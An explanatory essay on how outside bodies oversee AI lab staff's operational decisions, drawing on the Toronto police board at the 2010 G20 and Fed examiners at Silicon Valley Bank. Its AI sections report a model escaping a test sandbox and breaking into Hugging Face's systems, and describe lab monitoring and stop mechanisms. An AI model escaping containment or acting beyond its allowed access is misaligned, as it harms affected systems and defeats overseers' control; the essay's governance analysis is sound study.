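# How Outside Supervisory Bodies Hold AI Lab Staff to Account for Operational Decisions

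## Operators, supervisors and the powers between them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), make operational decisions every day, such as when to start a training run, how closely to watch a test, whether to stop it, and when to let staff or customers use the resulting model. Operators are the members of a lab's technical staff or management who make these decisions. Supervisory bodies are outside the operators' chain of command and are responsible for holding them to account. These bodies range from board committees to state attorneys general, and they differ widely in how much they learn about operators' decisions and what they can do about them.

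In a hypothetical case, a team is testing how well a new model can break into computers. The test runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but on Tuesday night the model reaches the open internet through a faulty network setting. The team stops the test and corrects the setting by noon on Wednesday. It then faces an ordinary decision about whether to restart the test that afternoon. Waiting wastes expensive computing time and delays other work, while restarting means trusting that the setting was the only hole. OpenAI's staff faced choices of this kind in the summer of 2026, after the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Who outside the team could learn of the decision before the test restarts, and could any of them demand reasons for it or reverse it?

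### How a lab takes operational decisions

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text; in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for doing them well. Evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, take place during and after training. Staff then use the model in their own work, often well before managers hold a release review and customers see it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges the company's safeguards by the same stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages and code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A supervisor who first hears of a model at its release therefore learns of it only after it has been trained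 and used inside the company.

Some operational decisions take minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a fragment of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning at greater length. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

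A newer system, Control Room, carries out such stops. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs a link to an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough. Each time the job requests output from the model, the software checks with Control Room that the job may continue. After an order to stop, output ends within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself goes down, no job gets any output. These are serious controls, but people and software at OpenAI raise the alarm, judge it and act on it, and no outside body takes part in the procedure as the company describes it.

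Restarting is slower and less mechanical. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff went through the paused jobs one by one. Written criteria for resuming a job are hard to find, at OpenAI or anywhere else. A post on the Alignment Forum, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, reports that a long literature search found neither numbers nor a solid framework for resuming. The usual formula, risk "reduced to an acceptable level", is circular because it doesn't define "acceptable". OpenAI has begun to fill the gap. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration. Without a standard for restarting, a supervisor can ask whether the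 team thought about the restart but has nothing to check the answer against.

Release decisions produce more written records. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the role of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, judges the remaining risk, and recommends for or against release. Senior management approves or rejects the recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "provides oversight of these decisions". That phrase alone does not show whether the committee learns of the decisions before or after they take effect.

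Anthropic is more explicit about the sequence. Its central document is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release may go ahead. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only after they have made it. The LTBT has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section on the company's review before internal deployment. But when Anthropic starts using a high-risk model internally between two reports, the next report covers that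 decision in retrospect.

Chief executives make the largest decisions themselves. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the delay would last longer if safety progress still fell short by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and not a response to any particular incident, so Anthropic can also shorten it.

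### Four kinds of supervisory body

Who picks the supervisors, and who pays them, varies by type.

| Supervisory body | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | The board, from among its own members | The company or its parent nonprofit | OpenAI's SSC |
| Trust | The company picks the first trustees, who then choose their successors | Usually the founding company | Anthropic's LTBT |
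| Contracted evaluator | The lab, by contract | Usually the lab | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Public regulator | Government or voters | Taxpayers | California's attorney general |

The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so its members help govern the organisation whose safety decisions they review. European law has given another board an oversight role. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes.

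A trust makes a supervisor more independent of the company, although funding is harder to separate than appointments. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what people may post on the company's platforms, now recruits its own members, but Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. A founding board member concedes this in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, which calls self-selected accountability "a contradiction in terms" but insists that Meta's funding has not compromised the board's independence so far.

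Contracted evaluators need the lab's invitation and usually its money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that labs grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. A lab can strongly influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. They propose remedies including disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that would keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The LTBT must approve the choice of reviewer, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

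A lab neither appoints nor funds its public regulator, but the regulator is also further from the work. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, the company's own staff investigate a safety incident and determine whether the law requires a report to the authorities, so the regulator's knowledge of the incident starts with the staff's interpretation of it.

### Six powers, from weak to strong

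The weakest power is an information right, which entitles a supervisory body to be told specified things within a set time, either on request or automatically. Anthropic must give its board quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and must brief the LTBT regularly on training, test results and risk analyses. It must also tell both bodies "promptly" about decisions on Risk Reports, but no deadline is set. Information rights also depend on information reaching the people inside the company who must pass it on. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally when it disclosed the six incidents in September 2026.

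An access right lets supervisors examine systems, records, models or staff directly instead of relying on a report. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the material they may see includes copies of models saved partway through training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they may talk to the researchers responsible. They get some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

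A challenge power is the right to demand reasons for a decision and have it reconsidered, with the answer on record. There are few clear examples at AI labs. The closest is from April 2026, when Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The reviewer assesses the report's reasoning, states any disagreements and recommends ways to reduce the risk. This falls short of a full challenge power because the policy does not oblige the chief executive to reply to the reviewer or reconsider the decision.

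A stop power lets a supervisor delay or forbid an action such as a model release. The SSC can halt releases at OpenAI. Anthropic's policy gives its board and the LTBT a narrower veto, which applies when the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models impose much of the danger anyway. Both bodies must then approve the Risk Report, while in other cases approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts the requirement for board and LTBT approval among the policy's additional oversight commitments.

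When a board dismisses someone, the decision in question passes to a successor. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. At Anthropic, the LTBT can elect most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, argues that this status would let the directors dismiss a chief executive and win in court even at great cost to shareholders, provided they had weighed the shareholders' interests by a reasonable process. The same contributor doubts that the trust will be a meaningful check in practice.

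Only the state can impose legal penalties. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. A court would have to uphold the claim before imposing any penalty.

A supervisory body's weaker powers can be more useful than its stronger ones. When the team decides on Wednesday whether to restart its test, a court case is a remote prospect, and a board is unlikely to dismiss a chief executive over one afternoon's work. A well-informed question about how the team knows there is no second hole might change the decision. The stronger powers also depend on the weaker ones, because a committee cannot halt a release it has not heard of.

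### Explaining and obeying

*Police Accountability Revisited*, a 1978 essay by the British constitutional scholar Geoffrey Marshall (reprinted in a 2005 anthology), contrasts a "subordinate and obedient" style of police accountability with an "explanatory and co-operative" one. In the first, the supervisor issues orders and the police follow them. In the second, the supervisor can require information about an event and an explanation of the decisions behind it, but the police still make the decisions. Applied to any operator, the first style amounts to directive accountability, a duty to obey the supervisory body's instructions. The second amounts to explanatory accountability, a duty to report and justify decisions to a body that cannot give orders about them.

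Marshall preferred the explanatory style for law enforcement for reasons of trust. Stenning's *The Idea of the Political "Independence" of the Police* quotes him as writing that many liberal democrats would feel justified in trusting chief constables above elected politicians to protect civil liberties and impartial justice. Marshall also thought the British arrangements lacked a body that could challenge police chiefs to explain their decisions and offer them advice without taking away their discretion. Such a body would have something close to a challenge power.

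Stenning treats control and accountability as two separate scales. A police chief can be free of anyone's control and still owe a full account of every decision. Stenning uses "independence" to mean only freedom from control, while others use it to mean freedom from both control and accountability. Operational independence is the doctrine that professionals in charge of operations should not take orders from their supervisors on particular operational decisions. It is compatible with a heavy duty to explain those decisions.

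Marshall's argument applies only partly to AI labs. A director who has never run a training job is poorly placed to give orders about one, which favours requiring explanations over giving orders. The argument from impartiality is weaker for labs. Marshall could assume that politicians had more reason than constables to bend the law, but a lab's operators work for a company that gains from moving faster, and many own shares in it. That is a reason to keep some directive power in reserve.

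Anthropic's procedure combines explanatory and directive accountability. Ordinarily, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive a decision and the reasons for it, so accountability is explanatory. When the decision relies on an argument about marginal risk, it needs their approval, and accountability becomes directive. Contracted evaluators are in a weaker position than either style implies, because operators owe them only what the contract provides.

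### Five conditions for changing a decision

Supervision changes an operational decision only if the supervisor is told in time, understands what it is told, has the right to ask questions, can alter the outcome, and is willing to do so.

Time is the tightest of the five. OpenAI gives its own teams 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic's Risk Reports appear two to four times a year. An outside reviewer of one receives it within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and has 30 days to comment. A review on that schedule can improve the rules for the next restart, but it is too slow to affect a test that resumes on Wednesday afternoon.

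Supervisors can also have trouble understanding the decisions they review. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A supervisor can follow the conclusion and still be unable to tell which evidence the staff discounted. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information has a related limit, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

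Outsiders often cannot tell whether a supervisor lacked the power to act or the will to do so. Just Security notes that the SSC's existence did not prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. The committee does not publish its decisions. It may have examined the plan and approved it, objected without insisting, or never considered it.

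Five requirements can each be likely to hold and still be unlikely to all hold at once. If each holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). For all five to hold together 80% of the time, each would have to hold about 96% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration and are not based on any actual supervisor.

Real failures are often correlated. A lab that reports late may well also give little detail, which leaves the supervisor less able to understand the matter or ask a good question about it. If all five conditions always failed on the same occasions, they would all hold 80% of the time instead of 33%. If no two ever failed on the same occasion, five separate failure rates of 20% would cover every case and supervision would never work. The pattern of failure also affects which repairs are worthwhile. When failures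 are independent, making one condition certain raises the chance that all five hold from 33% to 41%. When all five fail together, repairing one gains nothing because the other four still fail on the same occasions. The supervisor then has to address the common cause, such as its reliance on the operators for news of their own decisions.

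## The Toronto police board and the 2010 G20 summit

Civilian supervision of police, and the debate over how to do it, are much older than the supervision of AI labs. Ontario passed its first general law on city policing in 1858. Like a lab's directors, a police board is responsible for professionals who know more than it does, and it hears about their decisions mainly from them. When the leaders of the G20 countries met in Toronto in June 2010, the city's police board knew very little about how its force would police the event. The board later commissioned a retired judge, John Morden, to find out why. Morden's *Independent Civilian Review into Matters Relating to the G20 Summit* (2012) traces much of the failure to a misunderstanding of operational independence.

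### Where operational independence comes from

The usual starting point is the English Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis, ex parte Blackburn* (1968). Raymond Blackburn wanted the court to order London's police commissioner to enforce the law against gaming houses. Lord Denning, the presiding judge, held that the commissioner was "not the servant of anyone, save of the law itself", and that no minister or police authority could tell him to watch a particular place or prosecute a particular person.

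Denning's judgment gave police chiefs their freedom from orders, but in the same passage, which Morden reproduces, he accepted that the responsible minister could call on the commissioner for a report or require him to retire in the interests of efficiency.

According to the case note *Regina v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis, Ex parte Blackburn*, Denning thought chief officers had "a discretion with which the law will not interfere" in many fields, including whether to pursue inquiries in a particular case. If ministers may not direct a chief and judges mostly don't intervene, many decisions go unexamined unless somebody can at least ask for reasons.

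Canada's Supreme Court quoted Denning with approval in 1999, when it held that the head of the federal police takes no political direction during a criminal investigation. Ontario had already put a version of the rule into its Police Services Act of 1990. Section 31(4) barred a board from directing its chief on "specific operational decisions" or on the day-to-day running of the force. Under the Act, the Toronto board's seven members still hired the chief, set the chief's pay, wrote policies for the force and, after consulting the chief, determined its objectives and priorities. The chief had to obey their lawful orders.

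The best argument for the doctrine is that police decide whom to investigate and arrest, and a politician who could direct those decisions could protect friends and harass opponents. *Missing and Missed* (2021), the report of Gloria Epstein's Independent Civilian Review into Missing Person Investigations, describes the Ipperwash inquiry, which examined allegations that Ontario's government had pressed the provincial police to remove Indigenous occupiers from a park. The inquiry's head, Sidney Linden, found that the government gave no order, but that its comments put unwarranted pressure on the police during a live operation.

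Ignorance is also a danger. A board that normally meets once a month can't sensibly decide where to send officers during a riot, and an order based on half the facts may be worse than none. But both arguments are about the board giving orders, and neither justifies keeping it uninformed, which makes the danger of ignorance worse.

### What happened at the summit

The federal government announced on 7 December 2009 that Toronto would host the summit, and it named the venue on 19 February 2010. That left the police four months for planning that usually takes up to two years. More than 20,000 police, military and security personnel took part in the operation. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, led the joint planning unit and had the final say on security. The unit assigned Toronto's police to guard a fence separating the summit site from the city and to police the rest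 of the city.

Morden found that the police became preoccupied with the fence. On Saturday 26 June, as violence and property damage spread, officers assigned to the wider city were often standing near the fence, and the police lost control of the streets. The police asked the RCMP to take over the fence so that they could move officers elsewhere. Nobody had planned for such a handover, and it took more than 12 hours.

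Police arrested more than 1,100 people, according to iNFOnews' *Police oversight body was in the dark before violence-marred G20 summit*. They had converted a film studio into a centre meant to process 500 prisoners in 24 hours. The planners had no particular experience of mass detention and didn't consult the provincial ministry that runs Ontario's jails.

The board met 15 times between 17 December 2009 and 29 June 2010, about twice its usual rate, so it had many chances to ask about the plans. At the first two meetings it showed interest only in the summit's cost. In February, members discovered that local business groups had heard where the fence would go before the board had, and they passed a motion demanding briefings. But on 16 March the chair, Alok Mukherjee, e-mailed the chief, William Blair, that the board wanted reports on money, community and media relations, and staffing, and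 was not seeking confidential operational information.

The board never saw the police's mission statement for the summit or their 26-chapter operational plan, and it received no information about the chain of command. One member asked what safeguards would apply to a long-range acoustic device, a powerful loudspeaker for addressing or dispersing crowds, and the chair criticised the member for asking.

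In May, Blair asked the province for extra search and arrest powers around the fence, eight days before the matter first came up at a board meeting. The board didn't receive a copy of the request or the relevant Act. When Morden asked one member whether she had understood what the chief was requesting, she replied, "No, not at all." The day before the summit, Blair wrongly told reporters that the new powers extended five metres beyond the fence. The police corrected the error for their officers but not for the public. The board learned of it from the news and could not have corrected it either.

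### Asking and ordering

Board members mostly believed that they were responsible for policy and the chief for operations, and that operational information was therefore off limits to them. Mukherjee told Morden that "strictly legally, the Board was not entitled to that information", and saw what Blair did share as a sign of trust. Members said that Blair had never refused them anything on the ground that it was operational. Blair said that he withheld highly sensitive information, because members lacked security clearance, and the details of day-to-day work. The board's lawyer came from a city department that also advised the police, and one member recalled that the lawyer might occasionally have warned the board against straying into operations.

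The board had made the same mistake two decades earlier. In 1990 the force let a constable, Gordon Junger, resign on very favourable terms after serious misconduct, and the board knew little about the deal. An official inquiry in 1992 described a "Catch-22" in which the chief volunteered nothing further because the board didn't ask, and the board didn't ask because it "assumed the Chief would not tell".

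Morden's reading of section 31(4) depends on the verb "direct", which means to give an order. A board that asks for a plan, criticises it or suggests changes is not giving an order, and the Act put no limit on the information it could obtain. He also thought no one could reasonably call planning for the G20 "day-to-day" work. His reading would have applied to the fence roughly as follows (the examples are invented).

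| What the board does | Example | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | "Who polices the rest of the city if most officers are at the fence?" | Yes, before and after the event |
| Advises | "We think you need more officers downtown." | Yes, and the chief may refuse |
| Sets a priority | "Protecting the city comes before guarding the fence." | Yes, after consulting the chief |
| Orders | "Move that unit two streets north now." | No |

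The board therefore had a right to information and something close to a power to challenge decisions, but used neither effectively. Morden blames the board for most of its ignorance, though he also faults the chief's omissions. He is sure that a properly informed board would have put protecting the city ahead of protecting the fence, and thinks this could have reduced the breakdown on 26 June.

That is plausible, because board members don't need tactical training to ask who will be left to police the city. But the RCMP could overrule the Toronto police's planning decisions, and the board's questions would not have given planners more time. The evidence that the board was uninformed is much stronger than the evidence that a better-informed board would have prevented the disorder.

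### Morden's remedy

Morden proposed a procedure for consultation between the board and the chief. The first step is to decide which matters the chief must bring to the board in advance, because a board that received every operational detail would be overwhelmed. Morden called these matters "critical points" and defined them as operations, events or issues of force-wide significance that require advance planning and approval by the chief or a deputy. Examples include an international summit and a large operation against armed gangs.

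The chief must then brief the board before the operation. This duty falls on the chief because a board can't ask about something it has never heard of. For a major event, Morden wanted the briefing to cover who else is involved, whether the force takes orders from another body, the proposed priorities, any new legal powers the force needs, and tactics it may use. Morden thought the chief should brief the board even on secret matters, because members swear an oath and are legally bound to confidentiality, and the board can meet in private.

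The board uses this information to set the operation's objectives. The police write the plan, and the board checks it against those objectives and its own policies. Members may question the plan closely. Michael Kempa, a criminologist whom Morden consulted, gave the example of a planned operation to seize firearms. A board could ask how the police arrived at the plan, whether they considered alternatives, and whether the plan had worked elsewhere or was based on a hunch.

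The chief can reject any recommendation and makes all the decisions during the operation. Afterwards the board can ask whether the police followed the plan and, if they didn't, why not. Morden described the board as responsible for the "what" and the chief for the "how".

Toronto had already done something like this with Tasers. From 2004 the police showed the board draft procedures for using them, which the board used when considering whether to pay for the weapons and what reports to require on their use. Seeing the procedures hadn't led the board to tell any officer when to fire a Taser.

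### Patten's alternative

In 1999, a commission on policing in Northern Ireland, chaired by Chris Patten, proposed replacing operational independence with "operational responsibility". The chief constable would still take operational decisions without orders from the government or the policing board, but any decision could be subject to inquiry afterwards. Under the recommendations printed in The Irish Times' *Programme of action makes detailed proposals for protecting human rights*, the board could require a report on any aspect of the police's work, including an explanation of operational decisions.

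Patten's version covers more decisions than Morden's critical points do, and it stops the chief from deciding which ones deserve an explanation. But in Toronto it would have produced a full account of the fence and the lost streets only after the summit. Morden therefore borrowed the term and extended it to cover the period before an operation as well. Combining a duty to explain anything afterwards with a narrower duty to disclose the most important things beforehand seems better than either duty alone.

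Northern Ireland's legislation did not adopt operational responsibility as Patten had proposed it. *Patterns of Policing and Policing Patten*, a critique of the bill published in May 2000, argues that the commission paid too little attention to the role of the state and to vested interests within policing. It predicts that the minister and the chief constable will keep most of the control.

### What Ontario did next

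By the time Epstein reported in 2021, Toronto's board still had not written the critical-points policy that Morden had recommended. Her findings therefore show how supervision went without the full remedy and are not evidence that the remedy failed.

Epstein examined how the police had investigated the disappearances of men from Toronto's Gay Village. In one investigation, Project Houston, the police devoted substantial resources to an alleged cannibalism ring that turned out to be unrelated to the missing men. The investigation was clearly a critical point because a deputy chief had approved its plan, but nobody told the board about it during or after the investigation. A second investigation, Project Prism, eventually uncovered the murders committed by Bruce McArthur. In that case, the board's chair had heard about the missing men from a community member and asked the chief, Mark Saunders,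 who replied only that the police were addressing it.

This exchange suggests that timidity was not the Toronto board's only problem, since the chair asked a good question at a useful time and learned almost nothing. Saunders later told Epstein that he was reluctant to share operational information partly because he would have to track, for prosecution purposes, who had received what and when. She rejected this as a reason for withholding what the board needed, because a briefing can leave out most of an operation's details.

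Epstein also found the line between "what" and "how" difficult to apply in practice. Advice raises a related problem, since a chief may well take an employer's suggestion as an order. After Ipperwash, Linden had called the distinction between government advice and direction "neither sound nor sustainable". Epstein nevertheless kept the board's right to advise, because critics of Toronto's board had complained more of weak oversight than of meddling. As a safeguard, she said the board should always be able to explain how its advice relates to policy, priorities or its legal role, and should put its position in writing if the chief thinks it has gone too far. A written record lets others judge whether the board's pressure on the chief was proper, though it doesn't remove that pressure.

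She also widened the definition of a critical point. Morden's test would not cover operations that don't need a senior officer's approval, though some of these can damage a force's reputation or its relations with a vulnerable community.

Ontario's *Community Safety and Policing Act, 2019* replaced the earlier law on 1 April 2024. It still bars boards from directing specific investigations or the conduct of specific operations. Boards must now publish online their directions to the chief, which further protects against improper orders. The Act also allows regulations that would let a chief withhold information from a board. Epstein thought such an exception unnecessary and, if the province made one, wanted it limited to information that could prejudice a case or endanger someone.

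The board approved a policy, *Critical Points* (2025), on 14 January 2025, more than twelve years after Morden's report. The chief must inform the chair of any critical point in writing, and the board can set objectives, ask questions and give non-binding advice. If a member suspects that the chief has missed one, the chair can ask the chief to report on it or explain why it doesn't qualify. At the suggestion of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the board added an explicit responsibility to assess whether its policies are adequate whenever a critical point arises. Two months later, Ontario's Inspector General of Policing advised other boards to adopt such policies, according to Kingston Police's *Critical Points Policy* (2025).

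The duty to report still depends on what the chief believes is critical, and board members can ask only about events they have heard of. The policy reduces this problem by requiring training for officers ranked inspector or above, so that more people know what to pass on to the chief. It does not give the board its own right of access.

### What carries over to AI labs

The distinction between asking and ordering applies almost unchanged to AI labs. After a model escapes a sandbox, a lab's board could require someone outside the team to inspect the repair before any test restarts, and leave the choice of checks to the engineers. It could also agree with management on a list of critical points, such as the start of a large training run or the first internal use of a new model, and require a briefing before each. Morden recommended that Toronto's board have its own lawyer, who did not also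 work for the police or the city. A lab's board has a similar reason not to rely on the company's counsel for advice about what it may ask the company.

The argument for independence applies less well to AI labs. Denning held that the police chief was independent of ministers because the chief was answerable to the law. Police decisions do reach the courts, where an arrested person can challenge the arrest and a prosecutor has to prove the charge. A decision to restart a model test rarely gets that kind of scrutiny. Lab operators who were independent of their supervisors would still answer to an employer that gains from moving faster, so the doctrine might be most useful for protecting safety staff from executives.

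Trade secrets complicate the exchange of information. A police board has no competitors, so an oath and closed meetings do much to protect what it is told. Lab directors can accept similar duties, but an outside evaluator may also work for a rival, which gives the lab a legitimate reason to limit what it shows. As with Saunders and his prosecutions, it is hard to tell whether the secrecy is necessary or just convenient.

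Labs also decide faster. Planning for the G20 was rushed, but the police board still had four months in which it could have asked about the fence. A lab team may restart a sandbox test within hours, so a board overseeing the lab would have to set conditions for such decisions in advance and check afterwards whether the team had met them.

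## Bank examiners and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records and question its staff. Anthropic cites them as the model for its embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. Examiners had this access at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and documented serious faults there 16 months before it failed on 10 March 2023, but they were still drafting an enforcement agreement when it closed.

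### How examination works

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, divides supervision between its Board of Governors in Washington, which sets the rules, and 12 regional Reserve Banks, which do most of the examining. The San Francisco Reserve Bank examined SVB, in some cases jointly with California's banking regulator.

Supervision becomes more intensive as a bank grows. Once a bank has $100 billion in assets, it gets a dedicated team of examiners, which meets its managers regularly, reads its internal risk reports and examines particular subjects in depth. The Federal Reserve says examiners also ask several large banks the same questions at once so that they can compare the answers.

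When examiners find a fault that the bank must fix, they issue a formal finding called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Examiners also rate the bank, usually every year. The CAMELS scale runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. On a separate scale for large banks' parent companies, a rating of "Deficient-1" creates a presumption that the Fed will take at least informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding listing what the bank must fix. Formal enforcement orders are stronger, and a bank that violates one can be fined.

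Bank managers still make daily decisions, as a police chief does under a board. Unlike the Toronto board, examiners can demand that managers correct a specific weakness. Findings and ratings are normally confidential, which reduces the risk that a poor rating will start a run on the bank. Confidentiality also keeps depositors and investors from pressuring managers who are slow to respond.

### What the examiners knew

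SVB served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited money. Most of this money was above the limit for federal deposit insurance. SVB put much of it into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. A bank can avoid selling at a loss by holding its bonds until they mature, but only if depositors leave their money in place.

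The fullest public record is the review that Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, requested three days after the failure. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised SVB wrote it in under seven weeks, with full access to the supervisory record. The table draws mainly on the review's chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was SVB's parent company).

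| Date | What examiners knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | SVB was breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk | Gave informal advice but issued no finding |
| November 2021 | Its liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan were unsound | Issued six findings and put off a downgrade for governance |
| Early 2022 | SVB planned to assume in its models that deposits would stay longer | Recorded no concern |
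| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate | Issued three urgent findings |
| July–August 2022 | SVB was failing its own liquidity stress test | Rated governance deficient but liquidity satisfactory |
| November 2022 | SVB's models had predicted higher interest income while it was falling | Issued one finding and planned a downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Warned senior Fed staff in a memo |

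The examiners probably had their best opportunity to act in the summer of 2022. A new rule required SVB to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress in its own test. At the end of August, SVB was about $18 billion short. SVB's managers and the examiners both called this an "operational" shortfall, meaning that SVB owned enough bonds but hadn't arranged to turn them into cash quickly. The reviewers considered the shortfall an apparent violation of the rule, and thought it should have led to an urgent finding and a lower liquidity rating.

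On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. These two sums came to roughly 85% of SVB's deposits.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about triple the number at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. The review's itemised list gives the same total, which excludes four findings on consumer protection. Six of the 31 concerned liquidity and one concerned interest-rate models. Judging by their titles, 13 were about computer systems, data or information security.

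The ratings were more favourable. Examiners rated SVB's liquidity "strong" and its management "satisfactory" every year from 2017 to 2021. They did not downgrade any rating until August 2022, when they lowered management to 3 and liquidity to 2, a liquidity rating that still counted as satisfactory.

### Why stronger action came late

SVB's managers were most directly responsible. When the bank breached its interest-rate limit, they changed an assumption about how long deposits would stay, which reduced the reported risk but not the actual risk. They made a similar change to the liquidity test in October 2022. That year they also sold the hedges that protected SVB against rising rates. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. They replaced the chief risk officer and hired experienced staff, but by the time the bank failed they had only partly fixed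 the faults that examiners had found in the emergency funding plan in November 2021.

Looser rules let SVB hold fewer liquid assets than the earlier rules would have required. In 2018, after Congress relaxed the law, the Fed raised the threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. The reviewers calculated that SVB would have fallen short of the earlier liquid asset requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and about 17% in February 2023. SVB would have had to respond to the shortfall, although it might also have limited its growth to stay out of the stricter category.

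Neither explanation accounts for why the examiners acted slowly once they knew of the faults. After the August 2022 downgrade, they planned a memorandum of understanding. Officials in San Francisco, supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and the California regulator all helped draft it, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. More than seven months later, it was still a draft. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the Fed's procedures for moving from a finding to an enforcement action were often unclear, which may have caused delay.

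The presumption of enforcement after a "Deficient-1" rating was meant to make escalation more automatic, but it applied only once examiners gave that rating, and their caution delayed it. In November 2021 the new team considered rating SVB's governance "Deficient-1". The team and officials in San Francisco and Washington decided that the evidence was insufficient, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. Officials in Washington then allowed a six-month delay in the ratings.

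That decision also illustrates the culture of consensus that the reviewers criticised. The San Francisco Fed could set the rating alone, but in practice it sought agreement from Board staff in Washington, who also graded its supervision each year. Examiners who pressed a disagreement with Board staff were therefore challenging the people who graded their office. Board staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "strong" for 2022.

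The main dispute is over the cause of this caution. Staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to produce more evidence before acting, though no formal policy required it. The second review, by the consulting firm Starling, attributes the delay to a longstanding culture of risk aversion and to uncertainty over who could decide. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, said that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair at the time, had caused it (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026).

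Earlier failures suggest that the problem was old. The Federal Reserve reviewers cite a 2009 study for the New York Reserve Bank, which found that supervisors deferred to banks and that seeking consensus caused delays. In 2011 the Fed's inspector general examined 35 bank failures and found that many examiners had spotted the main risks but had not acted in time. The pressure that staff described after 2018 could have worsened this habit without creating it. Weaker rules could also have reduced SVB's financial cushion regardless of what the examiners did.

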